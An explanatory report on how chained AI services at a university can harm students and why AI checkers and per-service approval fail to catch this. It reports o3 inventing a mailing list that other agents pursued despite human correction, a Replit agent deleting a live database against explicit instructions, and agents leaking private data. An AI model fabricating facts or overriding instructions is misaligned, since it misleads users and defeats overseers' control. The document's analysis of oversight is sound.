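According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, an OpenAI model called o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with the list's name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and collected the addresses of the agents and the help desk.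 Sonnet's version included three venues, and o3 later added some media outlets.

The list became a little more convincing at each step. It began as a claim in a chat, then became a named file, and finally contained real addresses. Reid and colleagues, who retell the case, say that every agent that found the file treated its existence as proof that the list was real, and that each agent lost more than eight hours. Human correction failed for days. Reid and colleagues say a person eventually ended the search, while AI Digest writes that the agents gave up.

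This is a single story about models that are now more than a year old, and AI Digest considered o3 unusually prone to making things up. It is still relevant to a university that plans to let staff correct its agents in conversation, because the people in the chat were right, but the file was still there the next time an agent looked.

Nora's record could mislead people in the same way. The integrity office removes the flag, but the risk score, the chatbot's advice and her part-time status remain. The next term, a new adviser sees a part-time student with a history of risk and a reduced grant. Every entry correctly records something that happened, but together they give a false picture of her.

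Reid and colleagues also describe a slower drift that can happen without an initial mistake. The agents adapt to one another until the words they share no longer mean what the institution intended. Suppose advisers often respond to the label "at risk" by suggesting fewer courses, and a chatbot learns from their notes. After a few terms, the label may come to mean that the student should drop a course, although the university introduced it only as a prompt to ask how the student was doing.

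### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a model's output becomes part of its later input. The early-alert model recalculates its scores every week, and a dropped course is one of its warning signs. Nora dropped chemistry partly because of her score, and the model now counts that drop as new evidence for the prediction that helped cause it.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose Nora's own work justifies a score of 20, and a fraction *k* of each week's score returns the next week through the actions it prompted:

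next score = 20 + *k* × current score

If *k* is 0.5, a score of 20 becomes 30, then 35, then 37.5, and levels off at 40, twice what her work justifies. In general, the score levels off at 20 / (1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.8, it levels off at 100, the highest possible score, although her work has not changed.

A slower loop can form when the university retrains the model on last year's students. Nora's record contains a withheld mark followed by part-time study, so the new model learns that withheld marks predict part-time study, a pattern the old model helped create. The new model would even score as more accurate in tests on past records.

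Feedback loops can also lower risk scores. If the university helps its flagged students and most of them then do well, a model retrained on those results may learn that the original warning signs were harmless and stop flagging students who need the same help.

Sudarshan and colleagues list feedback loops between learning and teaching among the benefits of linking a university's agents. Such loops can help, as when a tutor sets easier exercises after a bad quiz and then tests the student again. The tutor regularly gets new evidence of what the student can do, while Nora's score mostly reflects what the university did to her. It is hard to say how strong loops like hers are in student services, because Reid and colleagues mention them only briefly and the values of *k* above are made up.

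### Private data in the wrong place

True information can also cause harm, even when every service understands it correctly. Suppose Nora tells the chatbot that she is behind because her mother is seriously ill. The chatbot includes this in its reason for the lighter course load and saves it to the shared record, where her lecturers can read it. Researchers often study such cases using the idea of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting where the person first disclosed it. Nora might expect her adviser, but not her chemistry lecturer, to know about her mother's illness.

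In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents respect such limits when colleagues share one system. They invented 265 workplace scenarios, some from academia, in which agents had to gather facts and make a decision. They labelled each fact by whether the decision should depend on it and by who was allowed to know it. Agents could complete every task without revealing anything private.

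The eight language models in the test included recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all had strong instructions to protect privacy. When a single agent could see everything, it passed on an average of 37% of the facts that should have played no part in the decision. When each person had a separate agent and the agents wrote directly to one another, the average fell to 19%, partly because less information of any kind got through. The separate agents gathered only 45% to 69% of the facts they needed, compared with 91% or more for the single agent.

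In tests with one OpenAI model, agents sent each other fewer messages once they had both private and shared memory, but they leaked more restricted information. The share of restricted facts that reached someone who should not have had them rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions. A shared student record is a form of shared memory.

The same model almost never passed on personal details that had nothing to do with the task (0.2%), but it passed on 36% of the private details attached to a relevant fact, such as the medical appointment that explained why someone was unavailable. Nora's remark about her mother belongs in this second group because it explains the lighter course load, so a filter that removes only irrelevant details would let it through.

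These percentages overstate what a single user would experience. Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if an agent leaked it in any run. They also counted facts that an agent gathered for a decision, even if the final answer didn't mention them. Their "failure rate" of 80% to 100% is even less suitable as a measure of leaks, because it includes runs in which the agents leaked nothing but missed a fact they needed.

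This weakness dates back to at least 2023, when *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* asked models to summarise a meeting that opened with a secret. The summary was for a group that included the person who was not supposed to know the secret. The models leaked it more often in a summary for everybody than in a list of tasks for that one person, possibly because they did not account for that person being among the readers. Reid and colleagues put the leakage rate at roughly 40%, even with explicit privacy instructions. A note in a student record poses the same problem, because the people who can read it may change from year to year.

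One leak may also lead to others. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a social network of 2,533 agents, each holding the private details of an invented person. Agents were more likely to reveal such details after another agent in the same thread had done so. The effect may be weaker on campus, because personal talk is more normal on a social network than in a registry. But an agent that drafts notes for the student record will usually see earlier notes, and if those contain details that should have been left out, it may add more.

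### Acting on another service's request

Nora's grant could also be cut because one service followed an instruction that another had no authority to give. Suppose the aid system normally recalculates grants in week 10, and only the aid office may order an earlier recalculation. In week 6, Nora asks the chatbot whether dropping chemistry will cost her anything. To find out, the chatbot requests her new grant amount from the aid system. The aid system treats the request as an order from the aid office and cuts her grant immediately.

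In what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem, a program without permission to do something asks one that has permission, and the second program carries out the request as if it were legitimate. The problem is older than language models, but Reid and colleagues consider agents especially prone to it because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. They explain the mechanism but give no rate, so it is unclear how often this happens.

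The aid officer has little chance of catching this. The number of credits and the rule are both right, and the screen shows that the aid system proposed the cut but not who asked for the recalculation. If the system had waited until week 10, the integrity office would already have cleared Nora, and the aid office could have considered an exception before she lost any money.

### When no service makes a mistake

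Nora's case began with an error that a more accurate detector might have prevented, but a similar case can begin without one. Suppose the detector never flags her essay, and Nora instead misses two weeks with flu. The record of her absence is accurate, and the early-alert model correctly calculates that students with such a record are more likely to fail. A lighter load is sensible advice for someone who has fallen behind, and the aid system applies its rule. Nora loses her grant because she had flu, although nobody at the university decided that this should happen.

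This is an emergent failure because the harm comes only from how the services interact. Improving any one of them would not help, since each already did its job. The university would have to change how they connect, for example by having the chatbot warn students who are about to fall below 12 credits.

It would also be hard to say what caused the harm. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why people cannot trace an outcome to its source. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but make it difficult to find the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm arose from many actions that were reasonable on their own. Better records solve the first problem and help with the second, but they show only that several services contributed in the third.

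This matters to a student who wants to complain. When Nora asks the aid office why her grant fell, it can show her that she had 11 credits. The adviser can show that she asked to drop the course, and the student-success office can show that it only sent her an invitation. Each office can defend its own decision, but none is in charge of the whole sequence of decisions.

### What is known about universities

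There is little evidence from campuses. Nora's case is invented, and none of the experiments above took place in a working university. Most of them involved language-model agents that exchanged messages, while many university services exchange only scores, codes and records.

AI services can cause some kinds of harm together without holding conversations. An early-alert model can misread a database code, later services can build on the mistake, and one score can influence the data used for the next. These risks already apply to ordinary software, although the percentages from the agent experiments do not. Results about discussions between agents are the hardest to apply, because a detector and an aid system don't hold discussions. Those results will become more relevant if universities replace such services with agents that read each other's notes and send each other requests.

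Sudarshan and colleagues found that most campus AI tools still work separately, so many universities don't yet have the connections that Nora's case requires. This offers some protection, but less than it seems to, because people can also move data between tools by hand. For example, someone might download a list of risk scores and upload it to an advising system every Monday morning, creating a handoff that may not appear in any diagram.

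Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no language models, is a well-documented example of a failure between record systems. Its tax records covered whole years, but welfare benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so the scheme spread annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and lawfully claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight. The system would then calculate a false debt for the months without work, even if both sets of records were accurate.

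Robodebt became a national scandal because it affected many people in the same way. A chain of university services is more likely to harm a few students at a time, each in a slightly different way. Reid and colleagues note that real-world data on agent failures is scarce. Public incident databases record harms only after they become public, and organisations have little reason to publish the subtler problems they find internally. So the lack of well-known campus cases is weak evidence that such cases don't occur. Nora's university would not know it had anything to report, because it has her recorded as a part-time student who received the correct grant.

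## Can AI systems check one another instead?

An AI checker is an AI service that examines another service's output and passes doubtful cases to a person. Each of the four people who handled Nora's case saw only one office's screen. A checker with access to every office's records could have compared the proposed grant cut with the open integrity case and made similar comparisons for every other student that day, which no adviser has time to do.

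### The case for AI checkers

An AI checker does not tire. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues had language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Each model marked 165 of them five times, and 87% to 99% of those stayed in the same degree class, depending on the model. Marks can still drift within a long session, because earlier grading biases later marks. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) therefore recommends a separate session for each submission, which is easy to arrange.

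An AI checker is also cheap enough to read everything. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, had a model grade 781 Estonian trial exam essays on nine criteria, one criterion at a time. This cost about $20, or less than three cents an essay.

There is some evidence that AI checks improve people's work. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students and 1,366 essays in an economics course. Teaching assistants wrote feedback for some students without AI help. For the others, an AI system suggested comments, which the assistants could adopt, edit or dismiss. The second group produced better revisions, and the assistants found the suggestions useful for spotting gaps. But the trial did not measure how many errors the assistants missed.

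The physician trial with traffic-light ratings and Barrak's chains of three models come closer to measuring error detection. In both, checks by other models improved the results. So AI checkers can help, but a university can't tell from these results how much a second checker adds to the first.

Passing only the doubtful cases to people can be difficult because an AI system's confidence doesn't always show which cases those are. The Texas scoring engine's confidence was a useful guide, but when Corsi and colleagues prompted their general-purpose models for a confidence level, the outputs were uninformative.

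### Why a second check may add little

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss *p* × *p*. If they tend to miss the same errors, the overlap is larger. Let *c* be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they miss exactly the same errors. Then:

share that both miss = *p*² + *c* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. For a thousand errors and *p* = 0.1, the first checker misses 100, and the value of the second depends almost entirely on *c*:

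| Correlation (*c*) | Errors both miss, out of 1,000 | Share both miss | Errors the second checker adds to the catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 3.7% | 63 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 6.4% | 36 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 9.1% | 9 |

A supplier who advertises two 90% accurate checks as 99% accurate together is assuming that *c* is zero.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more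 tempting than the others. But more accurate models made more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

Among the questions both models got wrong, this 60% is the share on which they chose the same wrong answer. It can't be used as *c*, because *c* measures how often the models are wrong on the same questions.

If a university compares two AI marks and sends any disagreement to a person, the number of errors it misses depends on how often both graders are wrong on the same answer and how often they then give the same wrong mark. Suppose each grader gets 10% of 1,000 short answers wrong, and when both are wrong they give the same mark 60% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 10 answers, of which six pass unnoticed and four go to a person. If the correlation between their errors, *c*, is 0.6, both are wrong on 64 answers and about 38 pass unnoticed.

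*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does report a correlation between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which averaged 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. This concerns the size and direction of wrong forecasts rather than missed errors, so it is not exactly *c* either, but it suggests that *c* could be high.

Corsi and colleagues found a similar result with real coursework. After allowing for the human mark, the three models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 with one another. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They pulled marks towards the middle, marking first-class work about 12 points too low and work below 50 about 12 points too high. They also agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where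 they matched the human marks worst, so agreement between models was not a sign that they were right.

These correlations may overstate the problem because the study treats the human mark as correct. If all three models responded to a real strength that the marker overlooked, the study would count this as a shared error.

### Conformity

A checker that can see the first service's answer may also shift its own answer towards it. This tendency in language models is called conformity, and it resembles the anchoring that pulls a lecturer towards a draft mark.

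In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 models answer questions alone, then again after reading that other models had given a different answer. When four others all gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned a correct answer for it on 23% of general-knowledge questions and 71% of questions about specific facts. When only one other model gave a wrong answer, which is closer to the position of a checker reviewing one grading service, they did so on 11% and 43%, respectively. Adding a short reason to the wrong answers made them slightly more persuasive, and AI graders usually supply reasons.

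Conformity can also help, because a wrong model may adopt a right answer. Hussain and Nielbo found this more common than a right model adopting a wrong answer. On general-knowledge questions, models that had been wrong accepted a unanimous correct answer about 60% of the time. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four models on seven sets of questions and found the harmful switch more common. Which switch is more common therefore seems to depend on the models and the test. Both studies used scripted answers and models whose weights are public, and the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

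### AI graders and AI-assisted essays

Some models also score text like their own more highly, a bias called self-preference. This matters more as students use AI to write. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 round, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classified as mainly AI-written, although the programme banned such essays.

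The researchers also built an AI scorer that rated seven qualities of each essay, such as grammar, clarity and voice. They weighted these ratings to match those of five admissions officers. Officers gave markedly lower scores to essays they thought were very likely AI-written. The AI scorer marked these essays down too, but less severely. Its greater leniency does not prove self-preference, because the officers may have been punishing a breach of the rules.

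Other results suggest that AI graders prefer AI writing, but don't rule out other explanations. In the Estonian study by Karjus and colleagues, an AI grader gave full marks to 19 of 20 AI-written essays. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) found that AI graders tend to score AI-written essays above human ones. People can also give AI essays higher marks. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) reports that three Korean literature students gave AI essays an average of 72 out of 100 and school students' essays 53. Nearly half of the gap came from spelling and a suitably formal style. The sample had only six student essays, but the study shows that a marking scheme that rewards polish will favour AI writing whoever applies it.

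AI graders seem to reward polish more than people do. In the British coursework, the combined AI marks correlated with 20 of 33 measured features of the text, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, while human marks correlated with five. After ChatGPT's release, the admissions essays improved mostly in grammar, style and clarity. A student who polishes an essay with AI therefore improves the qualities that an AI grader is likely to overvalue.

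In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav (2026) changed the style of student answers but kept their content. Both AI graders gave essays lower marks for grammatical errors, informal language and non-native phrasing, even when warned against this bias.

Suppose the grading service gives a polished but shallow essay 68 and praises its clear structure. An AI checker that also overvalues polish would probably have given it a similar mark on its own, and seeing the 68 makes disagreement even less likely. Because the two marks match, the university has no reason to ask a person to review the essay.

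### Models from different makers

Buying the checker from another company probably removes only a small part of the overlap. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites research in which the preference for AI text persisted when a different model did the judging, which suggests that models favour familiar writing in general.

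Averaging several models' marks has the same limitation. If three models' errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of *r*, averaging multiplies the typical error by √((1 + 2*r*) / 3). At *r* = 0.76, about the level in the British coursework, this is 0.92, a reduction of 8%. For three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be 32%. Corsi and colleagues found that combining the three models was not reliably better than using the best one. Combining them still gave some protection against choosing a worse one, because the best model differed between universities and nobody could have known in advance which it would be.

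Mixing models from different makers can even backfire when the models know who gave which answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven others. The models adopted it 13% of the time when the answers had no group labels, and 17% when the labels placed the seven in the model's own group. When a model outside the group was added with the correct answer, they adopted the wrong one 21% of the time. These averages cover several kinds of group, including arbitrary colours, and the effect of the wrong majority was not statistically clear for makers alone. Still, hiding the makers' names is an easy precaution. Having different makers also didn't stop the AI Village agents from treating an imaginary mailing list as real.

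### Answers before seeing other answers

If each model gives its mark before seeing any other model's, conformity cannot affect that mark, but the models can still make the same errors. The three models that marked the British coursework never saw one another's marks, and their errors still correlated strongly.

Telling an AI checker to stand firm is a poor safeguard because it can also make the checker reject right corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested five ways of wording such instructions. On general-knowledge questions, the most effective one helped models keep right answers 8 percentage points more often, but they accepted right corrections 15 points less often. Asking models to work through the question before answering improved both rates by 7 to 10 points in subjects such as mathematics, but made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. Essay marking will probably benefit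 less than mathematics because a mark cannot be worked out like an equation.

Separate marks let a university look for disagreements. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), an article about the British coursework project, suggests using AI as a "second pair of eyes", with large gaps between AI and human marks prompting another human review. But the models marked first-class work about 12 points too low, so a rule that flags ten-point gaps would send much of the best work for review even when the human marker was right. Flagging marks that are unusual for the model would be better. If it normally gives about 62 to essays that people mark at 74, a mark of 48 for one of those essays should be flagged, but 61 should not.

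### Fixed rules where rules suffice

Some checks need no language model. Queen Mary University of London's *AI for marking* advises staff to keep using traditional automated marking for coding tests, quizzes and numeric problems. When a program tests a student's code against known results, the writing style of the comments does not affect the outcome. This fits Jadhav's results, where style bias was minimal in mathematics and programming. Reid and colleagues observe that agents work best where a program can verify their output.

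Even essays have parts that specialised software can check. In the Estonian study, tools built to find language errors matched or outperformed language models on punctuation, spelling and formatting. Their advantage may come partly from the scoring method, because only they could give fractional scores.

A fixed rule could also have helped Nora. It could require the system to show the effect on a student's grant before any change takes her below 12 credits, whatever the chatbot and the early-alert model output. But a rule covers only the problems that somebody thought of, and a bad rule repeats the same error for everyone it applies to, as Robodebt's rule of averaging annual income did.

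### Human judgement on a random sample

People's marks on a random sample show how far the AI marks are off, and in which direction. Each university needs to check this for itself, because the direction can vary. The three models marked the British coursework too low on average, while Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a study of 50 bioscience essays in which ChatGPT tended to mark too high.

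Corsi and colleagues tested this kind of correction. They used 153 human-marked assignments to work out adjustments to the models' marks, then applied them to the other 608. Adding 3.9 points to every mark from Anthropic's Claude reduced its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. The tendency to give marks too close to the middle was harder to correct. Stretching the marks to match the spread of human marks also magnified the errors on individual essays, and the average error rose to 7.6.

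People can also use a sample to estimate *c*. Suppose they find 100 errors in their sample, and each of two AI checkers missed 10 of them. If both missed the same six, then *c* = (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56, and the second checker adds much less than its 90% detection rate suggests. But if only one item in a hundred is wrong, people must read about 10,000 items to find 100 errors. At the rate of 150 a week in the earlier staffing example, that takes more than a year. A modest sample is therefore enough to correct for a checker that is generally too lenient or too harsh, but not to establish that two checkers fail independently.

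Human marks also vary. Two people mark each Estonian school-leaving essay independently, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third marker. If a university adjusts its AI checkers to match a single lecturer's marks, it may build that lecturer's strictness into them. At least two people should therefore mark each sampled essay, without seeing each other's marks or the AI's.

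## Does approving each service separately cover the whole?

A university can also have a committee or procurement office test each AI service for one purpose and approve it before anyone relies on it. At the University of Sydney, for example, a review committee assesses outside education tools, and a deputy vice-chancellor must approve any technology that staff use for assessment, according to the university's *Should we use generative artificial intelligence tools for marking and feedback?*

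A committee reviews each service before there is a queue of cases, so nobody has to decide in a hurry at the end of a shift. It can demand evidence that no single lecturer could collect and stop a bad service before it affects a student. But good evidence is hard to get, even for one service.

### The University of Maryland's trial

The University of Maryland built a study chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that uses a course's materials to answer questions. Provost Jennifer King Rice asked for a study of its effects before opening it to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*.

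In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half to add the assistant to their classes (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The trial covered 2,379 students, and use of the assistant was optional. Across all courses, final grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower in classes with access, although the statistical evidence was weak. Where instructors with and without the assistant taught sections of the same course, the gap was 0.37 standard deviations. Students with access also took part less in quizzes, discussions and other activities on the course platform.

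Only about 15% of students with access to the assistant ever used it, which makes these results less alarming. If the assistant harmed only its users, their grades must have fallen by 0.29 / 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations, to produce the overall gap. That would move an average student into the bottom 3%. About 40% of users had only one session, which makes such a large effect hard to believe. Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that one could reasonably dismiss the findings for this reason.

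Access could still have affected students who never opened the assistant, for instance if their instructors taught differently. The two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance, since one harsh grader makes up about 7% of a group of 15. The trial also hardly tested the assistant as a tutor, because most instructors left it in its default mode, which gives direct answers. Only two ended the term with the mode that guides students towards an answer.

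Rice told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that "we don't have clear findings from the study", and in October the university was sensibly still holding back the wider release. A committee that had only read the assistant's documentation and tried it for an afternoon would probably have approved it without learning how few students wanted it.

### Approved services that change each other's results

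Even a clear result would have applied only to the assistant. Approving each service separately may not cover the whole, because services affect one another, updates change them, and some actions never go through approval.

The Maryland trial suggests how two approved services might interact. Students with access to the assistant viewed fewer course pages, by 0.37 standard deviations in the closest comparison. Liu and colleagues expected some of this drop, because a student can ask the assistant about a deadline instead of looking it up. Suppose a university also has an early-alert model that flags students whose page views fall below a fixed cut-off, originally set to catch the lowest 10%. If page views follow a bell curve and every student's total falls by 0.37 standard deviations, the same cut-off flags about 18%. At a university of 10,000 students, that means about 800 extra warnings,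 many of them to students who are studying as hard as before.

The size of this effect is uncertain, for the reasons Bartanen gives, but neither committee would have made a mistake. One approved an assistant that answers questions correctly, the other approved a model that worked on data from before the assistant existed, and neither had a reason to test the other's service.

### Updates after approval

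An approval also becomes less reliable when the service changes. Biranchi Poudyal of Charles Darwin University in Australia describes a hypothetical case in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, November 2026). A university approves an AI tool only for preparing a lecturer's feedback. After an update, the tool also suggests a grade and enters it in the marking system. The lecturer still has to confirm the grade, but sees the tool's score and reasoning first.

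Poudyal argues that this change needs new academic approval. Feedback helps a student learn, while a grade records achievement and often decides whether the student can progress. A supplier's evidence that the new version performs better doesn't show whether the university can still defend the grade as a judgement of the student's learning.

The proposal covers three kinds of change: a move from feedback to grading, a different role for the software in misconduct decisions, and a later human check. An academic with authority over assessment would decide whether the old approval still applies. Technical and procurement staff would supply most of the evidence, and students could point out consequences that staff had missed.

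Small technical changes can matter as much as new features. If an update raised the share of honest essays that a detector flags from 1% to 2%, false flags among 20,000 honest essays would rise from 200 to 400, although the lecturer's screen would look the same. Poudyal cites a study in which seven AI detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native writers. The study is too old to show how current detectors perform, but it is a good reason to test a changed detector on the university's own students.

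Reviewing every update would be impractical. Ten services with monthly updates would give a committee 120 reviews a year, and it would soon start approving them by habit. Poudyal proposes requiring new approval only for material changes, but several minor updates can add up to a material one. For example, a feedback tool might first show a range of likely marks, then suggest one mark, then fill it in by default. The committee should therefore compare each new version with the one it approved, rather than with last month's. It also needs to know when something has changed, which often depends on the supplier.

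### Actions that never reach a gate

A lecturer can also accidentally bypass an approval gate. Suppose a lecturer asks a coding agent for a script that copies marks from a spreadsheet into Canvas, a learning platform that many universities use. The agent asks permission to create the script, and the lecturer agrees. A server then runs the script every night with a stored access key and writes whatever marks it finds into the gradebook.

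No approval prompt appears when this happens. UT Austin's computing lecture *Authorization you build* explains that permission prompts cover the actions an agent takes during a session, but the script runs outside the session and connects to Canvas directly. The server's operating system can restrict which files and networks the script uses, but it can't tell whether a grade is right. An approval gate for publishing grades exists only if somebody builds it into the program that publishes them.

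The lecture illustrates the danger with an accident from July 2025. A coding agent on the platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The instructions could not stop the agent because its access key let it change the live system. The user later restored the data. Similarly, a policy that "a person approves every grade" does not stop a nightly script with a key to the gradebook from changing grades.

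UT Austin's remedy ties each approval to one exact change. The program lists the course, the students and their scores, then calculates a short code from the list. A person approves that list. The approval works only once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before publishing, the program calculates the code again. If anyone has changed even one of 120 scores, the codes differ and the program must stop and ask for approval again.

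This ensures that students receive the grades the lecturer approved, but not that the lecturer read all 120. It also works only in programs that include it. To know how grades can enter its gradebook, a university needs a list of every program with permission to write there, because its list of approved services will not include the lecturer's script.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act treats four educational uses of AI as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education suits a person, and monitoring exams for cheating. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act can also apply to a university outside the EU if the AI system's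 output is used in the EU.

Under the Act, the maker of a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer. A university that buys a grading service is therefore usually a deployer.

| Article | Main rule | Reach beyond one system |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Decides which systems are high-risk | Draft guidelines combine some systems with joint outputs |
| 14 | Providers must make human oversight possible | None in the duties described here |
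| 25 | Decides who has a provider's duties after a change | Components inside one high-risk system |
| 26 | Deployers must assign capable overseers and monitor the system | Data that the deployer feeds into it |

Under Article 6, a system for one of the listed uses can avoid the high-risk label if it does only a minor task and does not materially influence the decision. A program that sorts application documents by type might qualify, but a system that profiles people never qualifies. *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), the law firm Freshfields's account of the Commission's draft, explains that having a person approve the output does not remove the label.

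The draft comes closest to dealing with interaction because it would require a provider to assess several AI systems as a whole if they have a combined purpose or if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This would prevent a supplier from splitting a grading product into three parts that each look harmless.

It is less clear that the draft would cover Nora, the invented student who lost her grant after a false cheating flag. Suppose her university bought its four services from four suppliers. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider wrote in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, and none of these suppliers intended its product to help cut grants. The university's aid system may not count as AI, because it only compares a student's credits with a fixed minimum. The guidelines are also not binding.

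Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The provider can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but the university decides whether the reviewer has four minutes or one for each case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric.

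The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the university's own duties. The university's overseers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The university must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. These requirements are useful, but they apply to each high-risk system separately. Article 26 doesn't require the university to be able to match one service's logs with another's, which somebody would need to do to reconstruct Nora's case.

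One requirement in Article 26 does apply when one service passes data to another. A university that controls the data going into a high-risk system must ensure that the data are relevant to the system's purpose and sufficiently representative. If Nora's early-alert model were high-risk, the university would have to consider whether its input data should include a mark withheld during an investigation. However, a model that predicts who will drop out does not clearly fall under any of the four educational uses classed as high-risk.

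Article 25 matters most for updates. A university takes on a provider's much heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A department that started using a general chatbot to set final grades could do this without realising. According to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use. Connecting two approved services triggers these duties only if the connection amounts to a substantial modification or a change of purpose.

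Other parts of the Act do mention interaction. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems. Article 72 also requires providers to analyse such interaction, where relevant, when they monitor systems already in use. But these duties fall on each system's provider, which may not know what else the university has connected to that system.

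In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) trace this to the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each duty belongs to a clearly identified party. These assumptions suit an essay scorer much better than a group of agents that can change student records and send requests to one another.

### Limits on automated decisions

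The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

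The EU's Court of Justice extended this protection in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The ruling therefore applies to at least one kind of handoff, in which one organisation calculates a score and another uses it to refuse a loan. By the same reasoning, an admissions score that staff nearly always follow might count as an automated decision, even if a person signs the rejection.

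Britain has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make most significant decisions by software alone, with stricter limits where they use sensitive information such as health data. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and under the ICO's draft guidance, spot-checks would not count as meaningful involvement.

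Both laws concern human involvement in a particular decision. Nora's university could argue that none of its decisions was solely automated, because a person approved the referral, the message, the dropped course and the grant cut. Nobody decided that a student under investigation should lose her grant, but neither law provides an obvious way to challenge the sequence as a whole. Nora's best argument might be that the aid officer was not meaningfully involved, since nothing on the officer's screen could have led to a different answer.

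### Melbourne's and Sydney's rules on marking

Two Australian universities set different limits on AI marking. The University of Melbourne's *Using AI for student assessment and feedback* allows staff to use AI to support their evaluation of students' work if they review its output and remain responsible for the judgement. They may not leave marks to a new generative AI tool alone. It also tells staff to get an associate dean's endorsement before using such a tool and to let students opt out.

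Sydney does not allow AI any part in deciding marks that count towards a final grade. A person must also write the first draft of feedback on that work, and an approved tool can then improve the wording or suggest additions. AI may produce marks and feedback for practice work if students consent and staff regularly review the results.

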